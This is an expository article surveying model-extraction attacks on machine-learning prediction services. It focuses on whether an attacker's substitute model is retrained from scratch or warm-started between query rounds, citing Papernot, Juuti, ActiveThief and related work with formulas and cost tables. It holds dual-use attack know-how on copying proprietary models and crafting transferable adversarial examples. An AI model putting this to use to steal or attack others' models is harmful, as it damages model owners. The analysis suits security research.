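# Retraining the substitute from scratch or fine-tuning it between rounds of model stealing

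## Model stealing in rounds and what carries over between them

In model stealing, also called model extraction in much of the literature, an attacker copies a machine-learning model that they can use but cannot look inside. The owner typically puts the model, called the *target model*, behind an online prediction service. A customer sends an input, such as a photograph, and gets back a label, sometimes with a probability for each possible label. The attacker signs up as a customer, collects many answers and trains a second model, the *substitute*, on them. In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) distinguish two motives: theft, where the attacker wants the model without the expense of building it, and reconnaissance, where the copy helps to prepare a further attack on the target.

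A neural network's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the outputs fit the examples. An attacker who collects all the answers first and trains once picks starting weights only once. Many attacks train several times as answers accumulate, and each time the attacker can either discard the substitute's weights and start over on everything collected so far, or carry on from the existing weights. Starting over takes more computing time. Whether carrying on gives a worse copy is harder to answer and requires some exact definitions first.

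### The extraction loop

An attacker can send only a limited number of queries. Services often charge for each one, although the price can be tiny. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction*, by Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues, lists $0.0001 for an online prediction from Amazon, so ten thousand answers would cost a dollar. Services may also cap the rate of queries or watch for suspicious ones. *PRADA*, by Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018), describes a detector that raises an alarm when a client's successive queries stop looking like ordinary use. Attack papers therefore usually fix a *query budget*, the largest number of inputs the attacker will send.

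A small budget makes it worth choosing queries well, and the half-finished substitute can help with the choosing. Juuti and colleagues set out the general process, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Gather some seed inputs, send them to the target and store the answers.
2. Choose an architecture for the substitute (the number and kind of its layers) and train it on the stored pairs.
3. Use the substitute to generate or select new inputs.
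4. Send these to the target and add the new pairs to the store.
5. Train the substitute again, then go back to step 3 until the budget runs out.

The *query set* is the store of inputs and answers, and a *round* is one pass through steps 3 to 5. Juuti and colleagues call it a duplication round. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) call it a substitute training epoch. This can be confusing because an epoch ordinarily means one pass over the training data, and each substitute training epoch in their main experiment contains ten such passes.

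Step 3 differs between attacks. Papernot and colleagues generate new inputs. For each stored input $x$, they compute how the substitute's score for the target's label changes with each pixel, then shift every pixel by a fixed amount $\lambda$ in the direction given by the sign of that change. Each old input yields one new input, so the query set doubles every round, and $n$ seeds become $n \cdot 2^{\rho}$ inputs after $\rho$ rounds. In one run, 100 digits drawn by hand on a laptop trackpad became 6,400 inputs after six doublings. *ACTIVETHIEF* (Pal, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) selects queries from a pool of public images or text. It picks, for example, the items on which the substitute's predictions are least certain, meaning the predicted probabilities are most evenly spread. In both designs the next queries depend on the substitute's current weights, so the way an attacker trains in one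 round can change the data available in the next.

Model stealing in rounds is close to active learning, in which the learner picks the examples that an annotator should label. Chandrasekaran and colleagues treat model stealing as a case of active learning with the target model as the annotator. They note that an attacker can query any input, including artificial ones that a human annotator would struggle to label. The similarity matters here because much of the evidence about keeping or discarding weights comes from active learning and from work on data that arrive in a stream.

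### Four ways to train in a round

Training begins from some set of weights. The optimiser, an algorithm that adjusts them, takes a small batch of examples, measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones, and moves each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. The learning rate sets the size of the move. After many steps the weights settle. The starting point makes little difference for a simple model such as logistic regression, whose error surface has a single valley, but a neural network's error surface has many valleys, and the starting point can influence which one training reaches.

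The notation should therefore show both the starting weights and the data:

$$\theta_t = \mathrm{Train}(\text{starting weights}, \text{data})$$

where $\theta_t$ stands for the substitute's weights at the end of round $t$. Published algorithms often leave the first argument out or leave it ambiguous. The pseudocode of Juuti and colleagues sets random weights once, before the loop, and then trains on the whole query set in every round. Read literally, that keeps the old weights. Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025), in *Attackers Can Do Better*, pass the existing substitute into the training step in their pseudocode, which looks like the same thing, yet their accompanying text has the substitute train from scratch each time. Pseudocode alone is weak evidence of what an attack does.

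Let $N_t$ be the input-answer pairs added in round $t$, and $D_t$ all the pairs collected through round $t$. The seeds make up round 0, so $D_0 = N_0$. Let $r_t$ be a fresh random draw of weights, and let $c$ be a fixed set of pretrained weights, such as those of a network trained on ImageNet, a public collection of over a million photographs. If we start with 100 seed inputs and double the query set in each of two rounds, round 1 adds 100 inputs, for a total of 200, and round 2 adds 200, for a total of 400. The procedures differ in round 2 as follows.

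| Procedure | Rule | Starting weights in round 2 | Data in round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart | $\theta_t = \mathrm{Train}(r_t, D_t)$ | a new random draw, $r_2$ | all 400 pairs |
| Warm start | $\theta_t = \mathrm{Train}(\theta_{t-1}, D_t)$ | $\theta_1$, the result of training on 200 pairs from $\theta_0$ | all 400 pairs |
| New-data fine-tuning | $\theta_t = \mathrm{Train}(\theta_{t-1}, N_t)$ | $\theta_1$, the result of training on the 100 pairs of round 1 from $\theta_0$ | the newest 200 pairs |
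| Checkpoint restart | $\theta_t = \mathrm{Train}(c, D_t)$ | the pretrained weights $c$, unchanged since round 0 | all 400 pairs |

All four methods use the same 400 queries, since the attacker can store every answer and reuse it without querying again. They differ in how many of the training runs behind the final weights included each pair. After a restart, the final substitute comes from a single run that treats old and new pairs equally. Under a warm start, the seeds have been in three runs, the inputs of round 1 in two and the newest 200 in one. New-data fine-tuning uses each pair in exactly one run, so the last run leaves out the first 200 pairs, and the network keeps what it learned from them only to the extent that the last run doesn't overwrite it.

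The symbol $\theta_1$ stands for different weights in the second and third rows because the two procedures have already diverged in round 1. The 200 inputs of round 2 will usually differ too, since each procedure uses its own substitute to help choose them. This makes a real comparison of the procedures messier than the table suggests.

New-data fine-tuning is easiest to find among data-free attacks, in which a second network, the generator, makes up the queries. *MEGA* (2022) says that two of these attacks, DaST and DFME, generate a new set of synthetic inputs at each iteration and use each set for only one training iteration. Each round is therefore one small adjustment of the weights. DaST saves the substitute at every iteration and uses the most accurate saved version as its final result.

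### Data, weights and the optimiser's state

An attacker can keep or reset the data and the weights independently, and the names above cover only those two choices. (Resetting the weights and training on the newest pairs alone is possible too, but it would waste most of the answers the attacker has collected.) The attacker can also keep or reset the optimiser's state, which papers mention less often. Momentum, which Papernot and colleagues use, keeps a running trace of recent updates. Adam, which Pal and colleagues use, keeps running averages of the gradients and of their squares for every weight, and scales its steps accordingly. An attacker who lets the training program run on keeps this state along with the weights, but may well lose it by saving the weights to a file and loading them in the next round.

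In *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, Ash and Adams (2019) gave a network 1,000 new images at a time and compared starting from the previous weights with starting from random ones. They reset the Adam optimiser's parameters each time they added images in both cases, so any difference in the results comes from the starting weights. When a paper says only that training "continues", the reader cannot tell whether the optimiser's state carried over along with the weights.

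An attacker who saves one random draw, $r_0$, and starts every round from it is still restarting from scratch, because $r_0$ contains nothing learned from the target's answers or from any other data. The method formally resembles a checkpoint restart, since the starting point never changes. Reusing the draw removes one source of random variation from comparisons between rounds.

An experiment by Jagielski and colleagues suggests how much that luck matters, though they trained each substitute once and not in rounds. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, they trained substitutes that shared the target's initial weights, the order of its training batches, both or neither. The substitutes gave the same label as the target on 93.1% to 93.7% of test images. On images altered to fool the target, they agreed with it 73.6% of the time when they shared both and 65% to 67% otherwise. Sharing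 the initial weights alone made little difference on either set of images.

A warm start can have nearly the same effect as a restart if the learning rate is so high that training wipes out the old weights. It is still a warm start, because $\theta_{t-1}$ is what went into $\mathrm{Train}$. How much survives to the end of the round can be measured. Ash and Adams varied the learning rate and batch size and computed the correlation between each network's weights before and after the second phase of training. The warm-started networks that did best on unseen images had weights with little correlation to their starting point, and they took about as long to train as networks started at random.

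### The two meanings of "from scratch"

Extraction papers use "from scratch" in two senses. It can mean that the attacker discards the previous round's weights and starts again, which is the sense that matters when choosing between retraining and fine-tuning. It can also mean that a model starts from random weights rather than pretrained ones, a choice the attacker makes in round 0, even if there is only one round.

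Oliynyk and colleagues use "from scratch" in both senses in one paper. Two of their target models are ResNet-34 networks, one trained "from scratch" and the other by transfer learning from ImageNet, so there the phrase means without pretraining. In the appendix, they write that they train the substitute "from scratch" after each round of queries, but two of their three substitute designs start from ImageNet weights. For those two, the phrase cannot mean random weights without contradicting the rest of the paper. It most naturally means a checkpoint restart, in which the substitute returns to its ImageNet weights every round, although they do not say so outright. The third design, SimpleNet, has no pretraining, so for it the phrase means an ordinary restart.

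Papers on pretraining do not settle whether to retrain the substitute from scratch or fine-tune it between rounds. *Thief, Beware of What Get You There* (2021) observes that most extraction work on images assumes the attacker starts with a pretrained model, and it reruns an earlier attack, Knockoff Nets, with different pretrained weights. In the notation above, such an experiment compares $\mathrm{Train}(c, D)$ with $\mathrm{Train}(r, D)$, whereas the choice between a restart and a warm start compares $\mathrm{Train}(r_t, D_t)$ with $\mathrm{Train}(\theta_{t-1}, D_t)$. Pretrained weights could help an attacker greatly even if the last round's weights hurt, or the reverse.

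### Agreement, accuracy and transferability

It remains to say what a good copy is. Let $f$ be the target, $g$ the substitute, and $x_1, \dots, x_n$ test inputs with true labels $y_1, \dots, y_n$. Write $\mathbf{1}(\cdot)$ for a function equal to 1 when the statement in brackets holds and 0 when it does not. Then

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big(g(x_i) = f(x_i)\big), \qquad \text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big(g(x_i) = y_i\big).$$

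*Agreement* is the share of test inputs on which the substitute and the target give the same label, whether or not it is correct. It is the usual measure of what many papers call fidelity, which *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines as how closely the substitute matches the target. *Accuracy* is the share of test inputs that the substitute labels correctly. The two measures differ where the target makes mistakes, because a substitute that repeats a mistake agrees with the target but is wrong.

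Oliynyk and colleagues report a substitute that was more accurate than its target but still gave a different label on about one image in fifteen. The target, a ResNet-34 trained without pretraining, labelled 93.61% of the test images correctly. After 45,000 queries, a pretrained substitute of the same design labelled 96.67% correctly but agreed with the target on only 93.50%. It matched 98.44% of the target's correct answers and 21.13% of its errors. A training procedure that raises accuracy by a point therefore may not raise agreement at all.

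Agreement also depends on the test inputs. Pal and colleagues measure it on the test portion of the target's own dataset, which a real attacker would not have. Juuti and colleagues also use a held-out test set, and define a second version of the measure on inputs drawn at random from the whole input space. Scores on test-set inputs and random inputs are not interchangeable.

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a model gives it the wrong label. The attacker crafts these examples on the substitute, whose weights they can inspect, and then tries them on the target. Papernot and colleagues define *transferability* as the rate at which the target misclassifies them. Transferability does not closely follow the substitute's accuracy. In their experiments on traffic signs, examples from a substitute with 60.12% accuracy transferred as well as, or better than, those from substitutes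 with 71.42%.

Transferability is even harder to compare across papers. Oliynyk and colleagues point out that there is no unified measure, because researchers craft adversarial examples by different methods and allow alterations of different sizes. Their own test used a method that makes very small alterations, and it gave transferability rates between 0% and 16%. Papernot and colleagues used much larger alterations and reached 84.24% against a commercial digit classifier.

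## What extraction papers say about restarting, and why

Researchers who publish extraction attacks differ on whether they retrain the substitute from scratch between rounds, and few discuss the choice. Papernot and colleagues restart, while a software tutorial for the same attack almost certainly continues from the old weights. Pal and colleagues also restart, apparently from the same random initial weights each time. Juuti and colleagues' pseudocode keeps the old weights, but the programs they ran may have differed. None of them reports running the same attack both ways, so their papers are evidence of what attackers do, but only weak evidence of which choice gives the better copy.

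### Growing a query set from a few seeds

Papernot and colleagues designed their attack for someone with almost no data. They first queried the target on random noise, but the substitutes failed to learn from the answers, probably because noise looks nothing like the target's normal inputs. They instead start from a few realistic inputs and double the query set each round with the pixel-shifting step, which they call *Jacobian-based dataset augmentation*.

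Write $g_k(x)$ for the probability that the substitute gives to label $k$ on input $x$, and $f(x)$ for the target's label. The Jacobian is the table of derivatives of every $g_k$ with respect to every pixel. Augmentation needs only the row for the label that the target gave. If $S_\rho$ is the set of inputs in round $\rho$, then

$$S_{\rho+1} = S_\rho \cup \big\{\, x + \lambda \,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x\, g_{f(x)}(x)\big) : x \in S_\rho \,\big\}.$$

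Pixel values run from 0 to 1 and $\lambda$ is usually 0.1, so a pixel at 0.4 moves to 0.5 if brightening it would raise the score for the label, and to 0.3 if brightening it would lower the score. Papernot and colleagues reason that the attacker needs more labelled examples in directions where the output varies. They care less about the substitute's accuracy than about how closely its decision boundaries, where the predicted label changes, match the target's.

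As written, the formula moves each image towards a higher score for the label it already has. Juuti and colleagues describe the same step using the gradient of the classification loss, which points the opposite way, and call the result identical to the fast gradient sign method, a standard recipe for adversarial examples. In a refinement, Papernot and colleagues use both directions by multiplying $\lambda$ by $-1$ after every few rounds. After nine rounds, this raised a neural-network substitute's agreement with a neural-network target from 78.01% to 89.28%.

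A second refinement slows the doubling. After the first few rounds, the attacker augments only a fixed number of randomly chosen inputs. Ten rounds from 100 seeds then take 3,600 queries instead of 102,400. With both refinements, agreement after nine rounds was 82.90%, lower than with alternating steps alone but higher than with the original method.

### Ten epochs from scratch

In their main experiment, Papernot and colleagues attacked a digit classifier that MetaMind, an online deep-learning service, had trained for them on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They trained the substitute "for 10 epochs from scratch" in each round. When they later tested different substitute architectures, they again trained from scratch, for five epochs. This is consistent with their pseudocode, where the training step takes an architecture and a dataset, with no mention of earlier weights.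 They don't repeat "from scratch" for their attacks on a traffic-sign classifier or on models at Amazon and Google, but a reader would naturally assume they used the same procedure.

They report the substitute's accuracy after each round for two seed sets: 150 images from the MNIST test set and 100 digits drawn on a trackpad. The set sizes below follow from the doubling.

| Round | Inputs, MNIST seeds | Accuracy | Inputs, hand-drawn seeds | Accuracy |
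|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 24.86% | 100 | 18.70% |
| 1 | 300 | 41.37% | 200 | 19.89% |
| 2 | 600 | 65.38% | 400 | 29.79% |
| 3 | 1,200 | 74.86% | 800 | 36.87% |
| 4 | 2,400 | 80.36% | 1,600 | 40.64% |
| 5 | 4,800 | 79.18% | 3,200 | 56.95% |
| 6 | 9,600 | 81.20% | 6,400 | 67.00% |

The extra data may not explain the whole rise, because the schedule fixes the number of epochs. If the batch size stays the same, ten epochs over 9,600 inputs involve 64 times as many weight updates as ten epochs over 150. After a restart, the early substitutes therefore get very little training as well as little data.

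The architecture tests suggest that the lack of training matters a good deal. Substitute A, the architecture from the MetaMind attack, started from 150 MNIST images in both experiments. After two rounds it reached 65.38% accuracy with ten epochs per round, but only 30.50% with five. By round 6 the gap had gone, with 81.20% for ten epochs and 82.81% for five. The targets were different (MetaMind's model in one experiment, a locally trained network in the other), so this isn't a controlled comparison, but a 35-point gap that disappears as the dataset grows looks like undertraining.

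A second piece of evidence comes from Juuti and colleagues, who trained substitutes on ten natural MNIST images per digit, before any synthetic queries. With Papernot and colleagues' training settings, the substitutes reached 40.0% agreement (measured as an F-score averaged over the classes). Agreement was 82.9% when Juuti and colleagues chose the learning rate and training length by cross-validation and added dropout, which switches off random units during training to limit overfitting. The ten epochs from random weights in Papernot and colleagues' settings evidently leave much of the information in those hundred images unused.

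This makes it hard to predict how a warm start would affect the attack. If the substitute kept its weights, it would get another ten passes over the seeds in every round, so an undertrained substitute might improve just because it had trained for longer. A useful comparison would have to train both versions until they stopped improving, or at least give them the same number of updates.

In the main text, Papernot and colleagues neither explain why they restart the substitute between rounds nor vary its starting weights. They did vary the architecture, the alternating step, the number of rounds and the size of $\lambda$. Tripling $\lambda$ to 0.3, for example, cut transferability from 22.35% to 10.82% for adversarial examples with a maximum change of 0.25 per pixel. Extra rounds raised transferability by 3% to 9% when the changes were small or moderate, and lowered it by less than 1% when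 they were large.

### The tutorial for the same attack

CleverHans, a software library for testing machine-learning models against adversarial examples, includes a tutorial script for this attack, *mnist_blackbox.py*. The script appears to do the opposite of what the paper describes. These details come from another user's fork (copy) of the library, so the original may differ.

The script builds the substitute once, before the loop starts. In each of six rounds, it calls `model_train` on the whole query set with `init_all=False`, and it augments the data between rounds. Nothing in the loop reinitializes the weights.

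The option's name suggests that `False` prevents a general reset, and the rest of the script supports this. The tutorial has no remote target, so it first trains a stand-in, in the same TensorFlow session as the substitute (the session holds the current weights of all the networks in the program). After each round of augmentation, the stand-in labels the new inputs. If training the substitute reset every weight in the session, the stand-in would return to random weights before it had labelled anything, so `init_all=False` has to leave at least the stand-in's weights alone. From the second round on, the substitute has trained weights too, and the function would need a special rule to reset only those. A warm start is therefore by far the most likely reading. The script alone doesn't show whether the optimiser's state also carries over.

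The difference may exist only because whoever wrote that line needed to protect the simulated target, and keeping the substitute's weights could have been a side effect. (A real attacker doesn't need to protect the target, because it is on someone else's server.) This is only a guess, but it is a reason not to treat the tutorial as a deliberate endorsement of warm starts.

After six rounds of ten epochs, the tutorial's final weights have been trained on each of the 150 seeds sixty times, compared with ten times in the published procedure.

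Comparing the tutorial's results with the paper's wouldn't isolate the effect of the starting weights, because too much else differs. The tutorial uses a learning rate of 0.001, where Papernot and colleagues used 0.01. It attacks a local network instead of MetaMind's, and it stops at 4,800 inputs. It also gives the seeds their true MNIST labels and gets labels from the target only for the synthetic inputs.

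Other researchers have reused the loop. *How to use the cleverhans.utils_tf.model_train function in cleverhans*, a page of code examples from the security company Snyk, shows nearly the same lines in IBM's repository for ZOO, another black-box attack, and in the code for Defense-GAN, a defence against adversarial examples. Both build the substitute before the loop and pass `init_all=False` inside it. A researcher who reports a comparison with "the Papernot attack" may therefore have run a warm start if they reused this code, or a restart if they followed the paper.

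### Pseudocode that initialises once

Juuti and colleagues evidently distinguish between initialising a network and training it. Their second algorithm, which searches for good hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate and the number of epochs) on the seed data, includes an explicit initialisation step at the start of every trial. This makes it less likely that they omitted the step from their loop by oversight, thinking of "train" as including a fresh start.

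The search needs fresh weights for a reason that doesn't apply to the rounds of an attack. Juuti and colleagues split the seeds into five parts, train on four and test on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been the test set once. If the weights carried over between splits, the network would already have trained on the images in its new test set, and its score would be too high. They try 30 combinations of settings this way, and none should benefit from training done under another. In the attack itself, the attacker wants the substitute to benefit from earlier training.

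All this favours reading the pseudocode literally, as a warm start. But Juuti and colleagues present the algorithm as a general process and describe Papernot and colleagues' attack as an instance of it, mentioning the ten epochs in each round but leaving out the words "from scratch". Papernot and colleagues say they restart, so if the algorithm is meant to cover their attack, its training step may have to be read loosely. Juuti and colleagues also rerun that attack as a baseline, but they don't make clear which version they ran.

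A literal warm start would also match their hyperparameter search a little less well. They choose the learning rate and number of epochs once, by training on the seeds from random weights, and use the same values in every later round. With a warm start, the later rounds would begin from trained weights and might do better with other settings. Restarting would keep the starting condition the same as in the search, although the query set would still be much larger than the one used to choose the settings.

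### ActiveThief's fixed starting point

In the published ActiveThief paper, Pal and colleagues say that they retrain the substitute from scratch in each iteration. An earlier version, *A Framework for the Extraction of Deep Neural Networks* (Pal, Gupta and colleagues, 2019), adds that training starts "from the same random initialization" each time. The published paper leaves this out of its description of training, but the two versions almost certainly describe the same runs, because they report identical agreement scores for every selection strategy and budget on the six datasets they share. ActiveThief therefore resets the substitute to the same random initial weights in each iteration.

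ActiveThief trains the substitute for up to 1,000 epochs after each restart. With a budget of 20,000 queries, the attacker sets aside 4,000 answers for validation, starts from 2,000 random seeds, and adds 1,400 inputs in each of ten selection rounds. In every round, the substitute trains on all the training pairs collected so far. Training stops early if the validation score has not improved for 100 epochs (20 for text), and the attacker keeps the version that scored best. Undertraining is therefore much less of a worry than under a fixed schedule of ten epochs, so ActiveThief would be a better attack for comparing a warm start with a restart.

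Pal and colleagues also take a shortcut that depends on restarting. They compare their selection strategies with a baseline that picks inputs at random, and they skip iterative training for that baseline because, they explain, the substitute has no influence on which inputs a random strategy picks. That is right for a restart, where the final weights depend on the final query set and the random initial weights, and the intermediate substitutes affect them only by choosing queries. It would be wrong under a warm start, because a substitute trained ten times on growing random samples would not generally end with the same weights as one trained once on the full sample.

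Pal and colleagues doubled the number of rounds from 10 to 20 while holding the total budget at 10,000 queries. Agreement for the best strategy rose from 95.80% to 96.74% on MNIST, from 64.20% to 64.23% on CIFAR-10 (a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles), and from 72.71% to 72.78% on German traffic signs. The 2019 version includes a fourth dataset, Fashion-MNIST, where agreement rose more, from 73.51% to 78.84%. They note that more rounds mean more training time, but they don't mention keeping the weights instead of restarting, which would be an obvious way to save some of that time.

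*Supplementary material for ACTIVETHIEF* (Pal, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) contains no explanation either. It lists the step size, number of augmentation steps, number of seeds and total queries (9,600 for MNIST) used to rerun Papernot and colleagues' attack for comparison, but not the number of epochs per round or whether the substitute restarted. In the main paper, that rerun achieved 40.28% transferability on MNIST, and the best ActiveThief strategy achieved 59.55%. Pal, Gupta and colleagues present this as an advantage of ActiveThief, and it may well be one. But if the rerun followed the original schedule, its substitute trained for ten epochs in each round while ActiveThief's trained for up to 1,000, so part of the gap could come from training and not from the queries.

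### What the wording can and cannot settle

When these papers talk about "refining" the substitute, they seem to mean only that it gets better from round to round, so the word isn't evidence about which weights each round starts from. In the 2019 version of ActiveThief, Pal and colleagues write that the substitute is "refined" in each iteration, and a few pages later they say that every iteration starts from the same random weights. Papernot and colleagues also speak of refining the model, though they restart it too.

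The word "retraining" doesn't reliably indicate that the substitute was trained again from scratch. Tramèr and colleagues named two of their extraction methods line-search retraining and adaptive retraining, but in Juuti and colleagues' summary, these names refer to ways of choosing queries near the substitute's decision boundary. Juuti and colleagues run the line-search version with a quarter of the query budget on random inputs and the rest in a single further round, so the attacker has only one opportunity to keep or discard the substitute's weights. The summary doesn't specify whether the attacker keeps them. Tramèr and colleagues' results would be weak evidence about how this choice affects bigger networks anyway, because the largest neural network they tested had 2,225 parameters, while the smallest in Juuti and colleagues' tests had 486,011.

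In the supplement to *Knockoff Nets* (2019), by Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, "trained from scratch" means without pretraining.

| Source | Substitute's starting weights in a new round | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Papernot and colleagues | Random (restart) | Stated for the MetaMind attack and the architecture tests |
| CleverHans tutorial | Previous round's (warm start), very probably | Code of a fork |
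| Juuti and colleagues, own attack | Previous round's (warm start), if read literally | Pseudocode |
| Juuti and colleagues, rerun of Papernot and colleagues | Unclear | Description gives ten epochs per round but no starting weights |
| Tramèr and colleagues | Unclear | Summary by Juuti and colleagues |
| Pal and colleagues, ActiveThief | The same random draw every time (restart) | Stated, with the detail in the 2019 version |
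| Pal and colleagues, rerun of Papernot and colleagues | Unclear | Supplement lists other settings only |
| *Knockoff Nets* supplement | Unclear | "From scratch" means without pretraining |
| Oliynyk and colleagues | ImageNet weights for two designs (probably a checkpoint restart), random for the third | Text says "from scratch", pseudocode passes in the old substitute |

The last row is from 2025, so the ambiguity persists. Two of the "unclear" entries are baselines, and researchers usually describe the training of their own attack more fully than that of a baseline.

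Every attack in the table whose training data is clear uses the whole query set in each round, so none of these attacks fine-tunes on new data alone.

### Stated reasons and later ones

Papernot and colleagues give no reason for restarting in their main text, and neither do Pal and colleagues in either version of their paper or in the supplement. Juuti and colleagues give no reason for the warm start that their pseudocode implies. The closest thing to a reason is Juuti and colleagues' remark that Papernot and colleagues trained for only ten epochs per round to save time and avoid overfitting.

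That remark is an outsider's explanation of why someone else chose that length of training, but it is also relevant to restarting. If ten epochs are meant to limit how often the substitute sees each input, the limit holds only when the attacker discards the weights between rounds. In the tutorial, which apparently keeps the weights, the seeds get sixty passes and are the inputs most exposed to overfitting. Short training and restarting therefore make sense together, whether or not anyone combined them for that reason. Restarting isn't the only protection against overfitting, though. Juuti and colleagues found that transferability kept improving in late rounds only for substitutes that used their cross-validated settings, and they attributed the improvement to dropout.

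Experimental control is another plausible reason for restarting, at least in ActiveThief, which compares strategies for selecting the most useful queries. If every substitute starts from the same weights, differences in the final agreement come mainly from the queries. With a warm start, they would also reflect each run's earlier training. This control is useful to a researcher comparing strategies, but less so to an attacker who only wants one good substitute.

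Habit may also have played a part. Pal and colleagues took two of their selection strategies from earlier papers on active learning with deep networks, and may have adopted the training routine used in those papers too. This is hard to check, and it fits Papernot and colleagues less well, who present their augmentation as a new heuristic rather than a form of active learning.

Ash and Adams reported in 2019 that warm-started networks can do worse on unseen data, which is probably the first argument for restarting that a modern reader would think of. Their paper can't have been the reason Papernot and colleagues restarted, because they had been doing so since 2016. Pal and colleagues do not cite it in the published version of ActiveThief. Ash and Adams measured accuracy on ordinary labelled images, so the argument would still need testing on a substitute that learns from a target's answers.

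## What retraining from scratch costs

Retraining from scratch takes the attacker computing time but no extra queries, because it reuses the stored answers. Papernot and colleagues count 6,400 queries for six doublings from 100 seeds. That is the size of the final set, so they evidently kept the old answers and queried only the new inputs. Their pseudocode, however, labels the whole input set in every round, including the old inputs, which would take 12,700 queries if followed literally.

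How long the extra training takes depends on the hardware, the size of the network and the number of epochs per round. A simpler measure that doesn't depend on these is the total number of examples the substitute would process across all rounds if each round trained for one epoch. If every round trains for $E$ epochs, the total is $E$ times as large. The totals in this section are calculated from the published schedules; the papers don't report them.

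### Doubling and steady growth

Suppose the attacker starts with $n$ seeds, doubles the query set $R$ times and restarts after each doubling. There are $R+1$ training runs, and one epoch of each processes

$$n + 2n + 4n + \dots + n2^R = n(2^{R+1} - 1)$$

examples in all. The last run alone accounts for $n2^R$, so all the earlier runs together cost slightly less than the last one. With 100 seeds and six doublings, the total is 12,700 examples, against 6,400 for the last run. However many rounds the attack has, restarting never quite doubles the cost of the final training run.

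The early rounds add even less computation when the training set grows faster. Some of Juuti and colleagues' attacks multiply the set by four each round, which takes 100 seeds to 102,400 inputs in five rounds. Training for one epoch at each set size, including the seeds, processes 136,500 examples in total. Doubling takes ten rounds to reach the same size and processes 204,700.

The sum behaves differently when the attacker adds a fixed number of inputs in each round. With $s$ seeds and $k$ new inputs in each of $N$ rounds, it is

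$$\sum_{t=0}^{N}(s + tk) = (N+1)\left(s + \frac{Nk}{2}\right),$$

the number of training runs times the average size of the training set. If the seeds are a small part of the final set, this comes to roughly $(N+1)/2$ times the last run. Splitting the same budget into twice as many rounds therefore nearly doubles the cost.

### ActiveThief's 20,000 queries

Pal and colleagues set aside 20% of ActiveThief's query budget for validation and 10% for seeds, and spread the rest over ten rounds. With a budget of 20,000, the query set therefore grows by 1,400 inputs per round.

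The wording leaves open whether the 10% refers to the whole budget or to what remains after validation, but the plots show that it refers to the whole budget. The axis for queries used so far has marks at 6,000, 9,000, 12,000, 14,000, 17,000 and 20,000. Starting at 6,000 (validation answers plus seeds) and adding two rounds of 1,400 queries for each later mark gives 6,000, 8,800, 11,600, 14,400, 17,200 and 20,000, which round to those marks. If the seeds were 10% of the remaining 16,000, the second and third marks would be at 8,000 and 11,000.

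The substitute therefore trains 11 times, on 2,000 examples, then 3,400, and so on up to 16,000. With an average of 9,000 examples per run, one epoch of every run adds up to $11 \times 9{,}000 = 99{,}000$ examples. If all the runs last equally long, which early stopping doesn't guarantee, the attack processes about 6.2 times as many examples as the last run alone. Each run on images lasts between about 100 epochs, the minimum early stopping allows, and 1,000, so the whole attack processes between about 9.9 million and 99 million examples.

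Choosing the queries also takes computing time. After each of the first ten runs, the substitute predicts a label for every image left in a pool of 100,000, for a total of about 917,000 predictions. This takes little computation compared with the training, but one strategy needs much more because it also searches for the smallest change to each image that would flip the substitute's label. An attacker who kept the old weights would need the same computation to choose queries.

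### How reservoir sampling changes the growth

*Transferability in Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow, 2016) uses reservoir sampling, a standard way to draw a fixed number of items at random from a list, to choose which inputs to augment once the doubling stops. The attacker selects the first $\kappa$ inputs, then goes through the rest of the list. Each later input may replace one of those selected, with a probability that shrinks as the list goes on, so that every input has the same chance of being in the final selection.

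The first $\sigma$ rounds double the set as before, and each later round adds $\kappa$ inputs. After $\rho$ rounds the attacker has made

$$n \cdot 2^{\sigma} + \kappa(\rho - \sigma)$$

queries instead of $n \cdot 2^{\rho}$. The earlier figure of 3,600 queries comes from 100 seeds, three doublings and 400 new inputs in each of seven further rounds ($800 + 2{,}800$).

The training total also falls, but less steeply. The runs through the third doubling train on a combined 1,500 examples per epoch, and the seven later runs train on a combined 16,800.

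| Schedule | Queries | Examples in last run | Examples per epoch, all runs | All runs ÷ last run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 seeds, doubled 6 times | 6,400 | 6,400 | 12,700 | 2.0 |
| 100 seeds, doubled 10 times | 102,400 | 102,400 | 204,700 | 2.0 |
| 100 seeds, multiplied by 4, 5 times | 102,400 | 102,400 | 136,500 | 1.3 |
| 100 seeds, 10 rounds with reservoir sampling | 3,600 | 3,600 | 18,300 | 5.1 |
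| ActiveThief, 10 rounds | 20,000 | 16,000 | 99,000 | 6.2 |

Reservoir sampling cuts the number of queries by a factor of 28 and the amount of training by a factor of 11. The early rounds then make up most of the training, so an attacker can save a larger share of it by fine-tuning instead of retraining from scratch.

Reservoir sampling saves queries, but it lowered the substitute's agreement with all five kinds of target that Papernot and colleagues tried. For neural-network substitutes that already used alternating steps, the loss ranged from 3.2 percentage points for a nearest-neighbour classifier to 12.5 for a decision tree. Transferability fell less. Against a digit classifier hosted by Amazon, adversarial examples from a neural-network substitute succeeded 96.78% of the time after 6,400 queries with plain doubling, and 95.68% after 2,000 queries with alternating steps and reservoir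 sampling.

### What a warm start could save

A warm start saves no time if each round still runs the same number of epochs. An epoch over 16,000 examples takes as long from trained weights as from random ones, and drawing the random weights takes almost no time. The attacker saves time only if the substitute needs fewer epochs because it starts closer to a good solution. If every round after the seed round needed half as many epochs, ActiveThief's total of 99,000 would fall to the equivalent of 50,500.

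ActiveThief stops training only after 100 epochs without improvement, which can limit the time a warm start saves. Suppose a substitute retrained from scratch reaches its best score at epoch 200 and stops at epoch 300. A warm-started substitute that began the round at its best score would still train for 100 epochs, so the attacker could save at most two-thirds of the training time in that round. A shorter wait would let warm starts save more time but might stop some runs too early.

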